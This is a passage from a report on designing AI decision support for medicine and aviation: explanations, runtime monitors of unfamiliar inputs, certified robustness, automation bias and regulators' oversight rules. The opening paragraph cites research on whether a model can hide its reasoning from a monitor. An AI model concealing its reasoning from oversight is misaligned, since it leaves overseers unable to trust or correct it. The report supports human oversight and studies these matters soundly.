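Written reasoning can still be informative. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, the model had difficulty hiding what it was doing from a monitor. This may not hold for ordinary diagnostic questions, because a model may be able to answer many of them without written steps. A doctor should therefore check the model's reasons against the patient's record and not assume they show how the model reached its answer.

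### How much to show, when and to whom

Explanations take time to read. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step reasons averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the short answers. At 240 words a minute, the extra words add about half a minute per case, or ten minutes over 20 cases. The lists of five diagnoses were even longer, at 209 words, and did not clearly improve accuracy, so extra text is worth reading only if it helps with the decision.

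Zhu and colleagues suggest showing the overall risk trend and the three most influential factors first, with the full list available on request. They also suggest linking each statement in a written summary to the measurement behind it. Both reduce searching, but Zhu and colleagues have not yet tested them. Showing only the top three factors could hide the one that is wrong, so the display should also flag any old, missing or conflicting value that could change the output.

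Novices and experts need different explanations, because people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. A specialist may want the original scan or blood results and little else. A junior doctor may need a sentence on what the evidence means and what would count against that interpretation. A shorter explanation is not always easier for a beginner, because it may leave out knowledge they lack.

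The chest X-ray experiment suggests that the better type of explanation depends on both the physician's expertise and the system's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, the boxes were better than typical images for radiologists only at low confidence, and for other physicians only at high confidence. Radiologists may not need help finding an obvious abnormality, while other physicians may benefit only from a precise pointer, and the high-confidence boxes were more precise. This is a guess about one experiment, but it is a reason to test an explanation separately with each group that will use it.

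An early explanation can anchor people to the system's answer, just as an early recommendation can. Cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept advice, can counter this but takes time. In its guidance, EASA expects developers to consider when an explanation appears and how much detail the user needs.

For the feverish child, the alert could show the lactate and when it was taken, the rise in pulse, and the recent seizure as another possible cause of the raised lactate. The doctor can take in these three facts while walking to the bed, and the seizure is a reason to doubt the alert. The trend charts and similar cases can appear when the doctor asks for them, perhaps when deciding whether to continue antibiotics the next morning. The full list of contributions belongs in the engineers' log.

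## Using robustness to tell the person when an output can be relied on

An explanation can show the doctor which results raised the child's estimated risk, but some reasons for doubting the estimate do not appear in the child's record. The doctor cannot see that the developers tested the software on very few children with this child's heart condition, or that a slightly lower pulse reading would have changed the answer. Software can check for problems like these by addressing three questions:

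- Is this input of a kind that the developers tested the system on?
- Would a small disturbance to the input change the answer?
- Would a small disturbance change the explanation?

Each question needs its own check, because a model can give a very stable answer to an input unlike anything in its training data, and an explanation can change completely while the answer stays the same.

### Comparing an input with the tested conditions

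The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which developers have established a system's performance. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* that aviation engineers define an operational domain for the whole system and a separate ODD for its AI component. The two can differ, as when an airliner is allowed to land in fog even though its camera software has only worked reliably in clear daylight.

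An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares the current conditions with fixed limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Among other limits, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, descending at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. The ODD also required clear daylight and an unobstructed view of the runway. But the dataset had no weather information, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, and in flight it would accept an image taken in fog if those were within the limits.

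Fixed limits are easy to explain to a pilot, but an input can satisfy all of them and still look unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues therefore added a second monitor that measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejected an image if any of the four was more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

Checking one property at a time misses unusual combinations. In a children's emergency department, a pulse of 150 is ordinary for a baby and 12 is an ordinary age, but a 12-year-old with a pulse of 150 is unusual. The Mahalanobis distance can detect such combinations because it measures how far a case lies from the average, taking into account how much each measurement normally varies and which measurements vary together. *AT-CXR* (2025) uses this distance, along with a classifier's confidence, to decide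 how to route chest X-rays. *MaRS* (2026) has a network compress and rebuild a medical image, then applies the distance to the parts the network rebuilt badly.

Density-based methods estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data and flag an input if they were rare. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) does this with a normalizing flow, a network that converts a complicated pattern of data into a simple one whose density is easy to calculate. The test images included brain scans with simulated head movement, ghosting and noise.

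An unfamiliar input may also come from a patient who most needs attention. The 12-year-old's fast pulse could be a sign of sepsis, and if the reference data contain few severely ill children, a monitor will tend to flag such children as unfamiliar. If the interface then hid the estimate without comment, clinicians would lose a warning about these patients.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

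A classifier's confidence reflects how far one answer's score exceeds the others, not how closely the input resembles the training data. Checking for low confidence is therefore not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a classifier recognises surgical instruments, and a familiar image of a grasper gets a score of 2 for "grasper" and 1 for "scissors". The usual conversion into probabilities gives "grasper" 73%. An instrument the model was never trained on might show the same features more strongly, with more bright metal for example, and triple both scores to 6 and 3. The model's confidence in "grasper" would then rise to 95%, because the gap between the scores has grown from 1 to 3.

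*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this. A classifier trained on videos of human gallbladder surgery had an average confidence of 79% for the images from that surgery that it labelled "grasper". On images of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys, its average confidence in the same label was 94%. The model's internal features for many of the unfamiliar instruments were close to those for graspers. A surgeon who relied more on confident labels would have relied on the model more for the pig operations, where it had no relevant training.

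Calibration does not solve this, because developers calibrate a model on cases they already have. When Gutbrod and colleagues recalibrated their models with temperature scaling, it made almost no difference to how well confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### How often the monitors are wrong

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on microscope images of cells, surgical videos and brain scans. The table shows results for unfamiliar images that were fairly close to the training data, such as a different operation or a different brain disease. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of the unfamiliar images too.

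| Detection method | Unfamiliar images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers of the network | 12% |
| ViM, which combines internal features with the model's scores | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 51% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 63% |
| Model's confidence | 92% |

Distance-based methods did much better than confidence, but most still missed about half of the unfamiliar images. The 12% result may not hold in a hospital, because developers tune such a detector on examples of unfamiliar data, and a hospital cannot collect examples of problems it has not foreseen. This detector also worked best when the imaging equipment had changed. It separated cells from another species, imaged on another scanner, almost perfectly, but did much worse with a new cell type imaged on the original scanner, so it may miss a rare disease in an otherwise ordinary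 image.

In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that used the model's internal values. They recorded the ranges of values in the network's last layer before the output for correct detections in training, and the monitor rejected new detections whose values fell outside those ranges. The model made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from the paper's results.

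| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model's internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they withheld 41% of all outputs, and withholding that share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate among the images they accepted fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The monitor of internal values achieved most of that reduction alone, with about a fifth as many false rejections.

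This was a demanding test of simple monitors, because the model was small and an output counted as wrong unless the predicted box around the runway closely matched the true one. Besides predicting errors, the ODD monitor also flags outputs outside the ODD, which have no test evidence behind them even when they are correct. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good outputs to be ready for safety-critical use.

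Their results on damaged images were uneven. With the mildest level of random noise, the image-property monitor rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the model would have handled correctly. With a medium level of frosted blur, the model's error rate nearly doubled, to 39%, but the monitor caught only about one in six of the errors because the blur left all four image properties within their normal ranges.

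As with sepsis alerts, most warnings will be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day and the system has no relevant test data for two of them. A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar cases and detects half of the unfamiliar ones would flag about ten familiar cases and one unfamiliar one a day. Ten false warnings for each correct one could soon cause alarm fatigue.

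### Guaranteeing the answer against small disturbances

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no disturbance below a certain size can change the answer. One way to obtain it is to limit how quickly the model's scores can change. If F(x) is the list of scores for an input x, the scores are L-Lipschitz when, for any two inputs x and y:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

The bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. When L is 1, the list of scores cannot move further than the input does.

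Suppose a 1-Lipschitz model scores pneumonia 0.60 higher than the runner-up, heart failure. A disturbance of size d could lower the pneumonia score by a and raise the heart failure score by b, but a² + b² cannot exceed d². The lead shrinks by a + b, which is at most √2 × d, when a and b both equal d ÷ √2. The answer cannot change while √2 × d is less than 0.60, so it stays the same under any disturbance smaller than 0.60 ÷ √2, or about 0.42. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that for a model with any Lipschitz constant L, the answer stays the same under any disturbance smaller than the lead divided by L × √2.

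A large lead guarantees nothing unless L is known. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would make both the lead and L 1,000 times larger, so the guaranteed distance would stay the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that ordinary training leaves a network with an unknown L. Developers can get an upper limit on L by multiplying the limits of the layers, but the result is usually far too high. If each of ten layers could double a disturbance, the upper limit would be 1,024, and a lead of 0.60 would guarantee the answer only up to a distance of 0.0004.

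Some researchers therefore design every layer so that it cannot enlarge a disturbance, which keeps L at 1 or below. The model can then provide the guarantee on every run with almost no extra computing. Randomized smoothing, the other leading method according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), works with any classifier. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer. These repeated runs could take too long for an urgent decision.

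Neither method transfers easily to a language model that reads a patient's notes. The standard attention layers these models rely on have no overall Lipschitz limit. A small disturbance to a sentence is also hard to define, since "fever" and "no fever" differ by only one short word.

Limiting L usually lowers accuracy. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) compared constrained and ordinary networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The constrained network was right 67% of the time and the ordinary one 75%. Doubling the size of the constrained network raised its accuracy to 70%. On the easier task of telling cats from dogs, the gap was two percentage points.

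Larger networks may narrow the gap. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained constrained models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and reported certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at a distance of 1. Certified accuracy counts only answers that are correct and guaranteed, so it is a better measure than the number of guarantees alone. A hospital would still need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own images, because a guarantee against tiny disturbances might not be worth missing more tumours.

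### What the guaranteed distance covers

A distance of 0.42 means little to a radiologist until someone translates it into a change in the image. In a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a single pixel can change by up to 42% of the full range if no others change. If all 50,176 pixels change equally, each can change by only 0.42 ÷ 224, or 0.0019. That is about half a level on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, far too small a change for anyone to see.

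The guarantee is much easier to use with a few sensor readings. Suppose the sepsis model counts a pulse change of 20 beats a minute as a distance of 1, and a temperature change of 1°C as a distance of 1. If its leading answer is ahead by 0.60, these measurement errors would have the following effects:

| Error in pulse | Error in temperature | Distance | Answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beats | None | 0.40 | Yes |
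| 5 beats | 0.3°C | 0.39 | Yes |
| 8 beats | 0.3°C | 0.50 | No |

If the monitor's pulse readings are accurate to within 5 beats and the thermometer to within 0.3°C, the doctor does not need to repeat either measurement just to see whether the model's answer would change. This is one of the few ways robustness can directly remove a check. In the last row, the answer might stay the same, but the calculation cannot guarantee it. The scaling also has to make clinical sense, because the developer's choice of units determines how large an error the guarantee covers.

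A different scanner can easily change an image by more than the guaranteed distance. If it brightened every pixel of the X-ray by 5% of the full range, the new image would be a distance of 11.2 from the original, about 26 times the limit. The model might still give the right answer, but the guarantee would not apply.

The guarantee covers only slightly altered copies of the same image, so it applies even if the image shows a rare disease that was missing from the training data. If the model mistakes that disease for pneumonia with a lead of 0.60, it will make the same mistake for every copy within 0.42, and the guarantee will be valid even though the diagnosis is wrong. Displaying this output as "certified" could lead the doctor to stop checking, which would be dangerous.

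### Whether the explanation would change

A model's explanation can change even when its answer stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images in ways people could barely see. The model's answer did not change, but the heat maps meant to explain it highlighted very different areas. A radiologist comparing two almost identical scans could get the same diagnosis from the software with two conflicting reasons for it.

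This can happen because many heat maps are based on the slope of the model's score at each pixel. A small change to the image can reverse the direction of that slope while barely changing the score. A Lipschitz limit restricts how steep the slope can be but does not stop it from changing direction, so the guarantee for the answer does not cover the explanation.

Robust training seems to improve heat maps. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on images altered to mislead them. The slopes of these networks followed recognisable features, such as the outline of an animal, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Robust training could reduce accuracy on unaltered images, however.

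Serrurier and colleagues measured the improvement for 1-Lipschitz networks trained with a loss function from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. They compared each heat map with maps for nearby images, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order of importance stays the same. On ImageNet, the correlation for simple slope maps was 0.40 with the constrained network and 0.26 with the ordinary one, so the constrained network's maps were steadier but still changed a good deal.

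The constrained network's simple maps were also better at identifying the pixels that affected its score, though Grad-CAM did slightly worse on this measure with the constrained network on ImageNet. The constrained networks were trained with a different loss function from the ordinary ones, so the Lipschitz limit may not explain all of the improvement.

Serrurier and colleagues then compared the heat maps with a large set of everyday photographs on which people had marked the areas they considered important. The constrained networks' maps matched these areas better than the maps from more than 100 other networks. No one in the study used the maps to make a decision, so it cannot show whether they help people accept right answers or reject wrong ones.

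Clearer maps may not be enough. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from biased models. A steadier map of a biased model could highlight the same irrelevant area more consistently and look more convincing, so designers need to test it with wrong outputs before using it as a safeguard.

A designer can still prevent some confusion by testing the explanation before displaying it. The sepsis software could rerun its calculation with small changes to the pulse and temperature, within measurement error. If the most important factor keeps switching between lactate and pulse, the display can list both without ranking them.

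### Turning the checks into a display

When a check fails, a useful message names the check in terms the user knows, such as clinical terms for a doctor, and gives the fallback, meaning what to use instead. A message such as "robustness check failed" leaves the doctor to work out what went wrong and what to do about it. The hypothetical messages below name the failed check and the fallback for the sepsis software and the runway detector.

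| Failed check | Message | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| ODD limit | "No sepsis estimate: not tested in babies under 1 month. Use the newborn protocol." | Withheld |
| Familiarity of the input | "Risk 27%. Outside tested conditions: unusual pulse for age. Examine the child before using this estimate." | Shown with a mark |
| Stability of the answer | "Alert depends on pulse: at 142 instead of 147, there would be no alert. Repeat the reading." | Shown with the reading to check |
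| Stability of the explanation | "Pulse and lactate both contributed; their order is uncertain." | Shown without a ranking |
| Familiarity of the camera image | "Runway position unavailable: image unlike those tested. Use instrument guidance." | Withheld |

Withholding an output makes sense when the input clearly breaks a limit and the person has another way to decide. Marking the output as possibly unreliable is better when the monitor is often wrong or the output may still be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' image-labelling experiment, withholding advice on every distorted image would have removed helpful advice as well as harmful advice.

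Marking an output as unreliable also has a drawback, because the person still sees the answer and may find it hard to disregard. If the display shows "Risk 27%" in large type and the warning in small grey letters, the doctor may remember only the number. The warning should appear before or beside the number and be at least as prominent.

A failed certificate shows only that the software could not rule out a change in the answer. The software has to run the model with a pulse of 142 and confirm that the alert disappears before displaying that to the doctor. Otherwise, the message should say only that the answer is not guaranteed within the pulse reading's measurement error. With either message, the doctor knows to repeat the pulse reading, which takes less effort than reconsidering the whole case.

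The fallback must work in the conditions that caused the failure. If fog has made one camera's image unfamiliar to the runway detector, it will probably affect a second camera too, but radio-based guidance can still work. The pilots also need time to switch. If the detector withholds its output a few seconds before touchdown, they have little chance to recover, so the system should run its checks early in the approach and report a failure while the crew can still abandon the landing calmly.

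Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, but camera software may check many images every second. A display that followed every result could flicker between a runway position and a warning. Requiring several failures in a row before showing a warning would steady the display but slightly delay real warnings. Developers would have to measure that delay on continuous video.

The display matters just as much when every check passes. A green "safe to use" label would have been wrong for nearly 18% of the runway images that passed all three monitors. "Input within tested limits" is more accurate, though busy people may still read it as approval. Showing nothing avoids false assurance, but people then need another way to tell a passed check from a monitor that has stopped working. A small status light, kept away from the recommendation, would show that the monitor is running without suggesting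 that the recommendation is correct.

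## Keeping people checking when the system is usually right

The better a system is, the less a person gains from checking it. A doctor who checks every output of the sepsis software encounters an error about once in 10 checks if the software is right 90% of the time, and once in 100 if it is right 99% of the time. Skipping a check saves time right away and almost never causes visible harm, so the doctor learns to skip more of them. Time pressure strengthens the habit. Agreeing also takes only one click, while disagreeing means working out another answer and perhaps defending it to a colleague.

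People also miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Less checking can cancel part of the benefit of a better system. Suppose software makes ten errors in 100 cases and the doctor catches eight, so two reach patients. A new version makes only one error in 100 cases, but the doctor now catches only 20% of errors, so an average of 0.8 reach patients. The tenfold improvement in the software has reduced the patients' risk by a factor of only 2.5. If a new scanner or a change in the patient population then pushes the error rate back up to ten in 100 without anyone noticing, and the doctor still catches only 20%,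 eight errors will reach patients.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

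In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table shows the results for scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right → AI wrong | Brain scans rated clear: no AI → false AI finding |
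|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only in the brain scan study, and each percentage in that study comes from just 30 readings. The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they probably overstate the harm of wrong advice relative to no advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The effect in practice could be smaller because radiologists take more care over real patients, or larger because rarer errors give them less reason to check.

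An AI that flags nothing can also mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cases less, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so its results are weak evidence of how often this happens in routine screening.

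Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses still follow some of its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

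Those scores average all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so that loss includes the effect of not having good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

People may also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

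AI can still improve results overall, even if people sometimes follow its wrong advice. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were no more common with AI.

### Making people think before they accept

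In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 online participants, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who do not.

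In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study led by Orson Xu, physicians deferred more to an AI dermatology tool when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if the answer came with a written explanation. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than medical students did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 US clinicians to give their own diagnosis either before or after seeing advice from a customised GPT-4, and found no overall benefit from answering first. Clinicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first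 took 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

The AI's accuracy helps reconcile the two studies. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in their trial. GPT-4 alone scored 87% and clinicians without it scored 75%, so deferring to it usually helped. Answering first can protect doctors from wrong advice but can also make them slower to accept correct advice. Answering first is most useful when the AI is often wrong or when the doctor has information the AI lacks, such as how the child looks.

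In the trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A doctor could mistake this repetition for independent agreement. Designers can prevent this by having the model analyse the case without the doctor's diagnoses and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer.

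Having clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI's advice also lets a hospital count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to worsen their effect on performance.

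Another remedy is to require a reason before the person can accept the system's answer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation bias errors in a simulated flight task when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. A required reason might create some of the same accountability, but doctors who have to justify every acceptance will soon paste in a stock phrase. The interface could instead ask for one observation that supports the answer, such as "cold hands, slow to respond", which is harder to give without looking at the child. No request appears when the system stays silent, so this remedy cannot prevent a doctor from missing what the system missed.

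### Prompting in doubtful cases and planting errors

A prompt that appears only in doubtful cases saves effort on the rest. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. This rating averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

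The warnings probably did more than make people think, because the traffic light also gave them information from three other models. Deliberate errors may be unusually easy for those models to detect. If all the models learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light would be green when the physician most needed a warning. The hospital would also have to run four models instead of one. A cheaper version could use the checks for unfamiliar inputs and unstable answers, but those checks also miss many errors.

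Planting known errors makes mistakes less rare, which gives people a reason to keep checking. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a process control simulation with 24 participants, in which people who had experienced rare failures of a decision aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly.

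In live care, a planted error could reach a patient if the doctor missed it or left to answer another alarm. Simulations and old cases avoid this risk, though people may check more carefully when they know it is an exercise. Planted errors may also make people too suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that concentrating cancers in a reading list may unconsciously change how readily radiologists call an image abnormal. Staff should know in advance that the hospital plants errors, and should learn straight away which errors were planted.

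### Loss of skill

A person who relies on the system for long enough may lose the ability to check it. The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

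The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done on days when the AI was off. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older. These adjustments cannot remove every difference, and the centres had not recorded why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones needed the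 examination. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per examination in both periods.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They seem more likely to have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the AI's marker to appear on the screen. In an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes less when AI assisted them, which fits this explanation. Their old habits might return within weeks of practice, but nobody has tested that in these doctors.

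In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may focus more on other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The study doesn't show whether doctors did anything else better. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

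Loss of skill could make AI look better than it is. A meta-analysis of 20 trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the unaided detection rate of doctors in the comparison groups had already fallen by six points through loss of skill, the real gain over their earlier performance would be only about two points. Nobody has shown that this happened.

Sánchez searched peer-reviewed work up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. Evidence from aviation suggests that thinking skills may fade faster than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and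 recognising instrument failures. Checking an AI's recommendation depends more on skills like these than on manual ones.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinicians practise without the aid, during routine work or in simulation, and that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. If the aid works, however, patients treated on days when it is switched off lose its benefit. A doctor could instead examine a section of bowel unaided and then look again with the AI on, which would take longer but give immediate feedback on anything missed.

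### Choosing where to add effort

All these remedies add back effort that the interface was built to remove. Designers can limit this by removing searching and arithmetic and adding back only judgement, though judgement also takes time and working memory. Few trials have measured how much time and effort the remedies add, so most entries in this table are reasoned estimates.

| Remedy | Time | Mental load | Acceptance |
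|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | About 1 to 1.5 minutes a case in Everett and colleagues' trial | Nearly all the work of deciding alone | High in that trial, but lower in the meal experiment |
| Delaying the output | The length of the delay | Low if the person can use the wait to think | Poor if they have already finished |
| Giving a reason | A few seconds to a minute | Low for one observation, higher for an argument | Falls if the request appears every time |
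| Prompting in doubtful cases | None in most cases | Concentrated in hard cases | Depends on how often the doubt is justified |
| Planting errors | One extra check for each planted error | More vigilance throughout | Poor if people feel tricked |
| Practising without the aid | Whole sessions | The full load of working alone | Hard to justify if patients lose a benefit |

To choose where a remedy is worthwhile, the designer can estimate how much work it takes to catch one more error:

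minutes per extra error caught = minutes added per case ÷ (chance the AI is wrong × extra chance of catching the error)

The hospital or airline can estimate the AI's error rate from past cases, and can run a simulation that includes wrong advice to estimate the extra chance of catching an error. The designer then weighs the result against the harm an error would do. The figures below are invented.

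| Case | Added step | Chance the AI is wrong | Extra chance of catching it | Work per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, ordinary patient | Doctor judges first (1 minute) | 1 in 200 | 30 points | 11 hours |
| Sepsis, system marks case as doubtful | Doctor judges first (1 minute) | 1 in 10 | 30 points | 33 minutes |
| Diversion fuel calculation | Crew make a rough estimate (30 seconds) | 1 in 1,000 | 80 points | 10 hours |
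| Pump setting at the methanol tank | Operator waits before accepting (1 minute) | 1 in 20 | 2 points | 17 hours |

Although missing sepsis can kill a child, the 11 hours come from other patients' care. Judging first can also lead the doctor to reject right answers. Suppose it does so for one right answer in 100. The doctor would then make about two new errors in every 200 cases, while catching 0.3 more AI errors among 200 ordinary patients or six more among 200 doubtful cases. The designer should therefore ask the doctor to judge first only in doubtful cases. If a child is already deteriorating, the warning should appear at once.

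The fuel check takes almost as much work per error as judging ordinary sepsis cases first, but it is easier to justify because an error could kill everyone on board, a rough estimate is unlikely to make the crew reject a correct figure, and diversions are rare. The system should prompt the crew for the estimate while they are circling and drop the request if the deadline for an airport is close.

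Making the tank operator wait would achieve very little, because the redesigned display already lets them compare the two flows and they would catch most errors anyway. The pressure would also keep falling during the wait. An automatic cut-out that stops the pump at the lowest safe pressure would protect the tank better than another minute of thought.

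## Meeting the rules on human oversight

Designers can't freely decide how much checking to leave to people, because regulators have begun to set out what a person needs to oversee an AI system. Aviation regulators give the most detailed account, though most of it is not yet binding. In US medicine, software may be exempt from device regulation if doctors can check its advice for themselves.

### EASA's levels

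EASA, the European aviation regulator, published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance, but manufacturers can use them to prepare for approval until formal rules arrive. EASA divides Levels 1 and 2 as follows.

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | Human factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
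| 1A, augmentation | Adds to what a person perceives, without changing how they work | Improved display of nearby traffic | Existing rules for interface design |
| 1B, assistance | Helps a person choose a decision or action | An assistant that proposes a diversion | Adds principles for explanations |
| 2A, cooperation | Does agreed tasks towards the person's goal and reports back | Automatic set-up for an approach | Adds objectives for teamwork and errors |
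| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal, discusses options and can reallocate tasks | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Adds shared situation awareness and negotiation |

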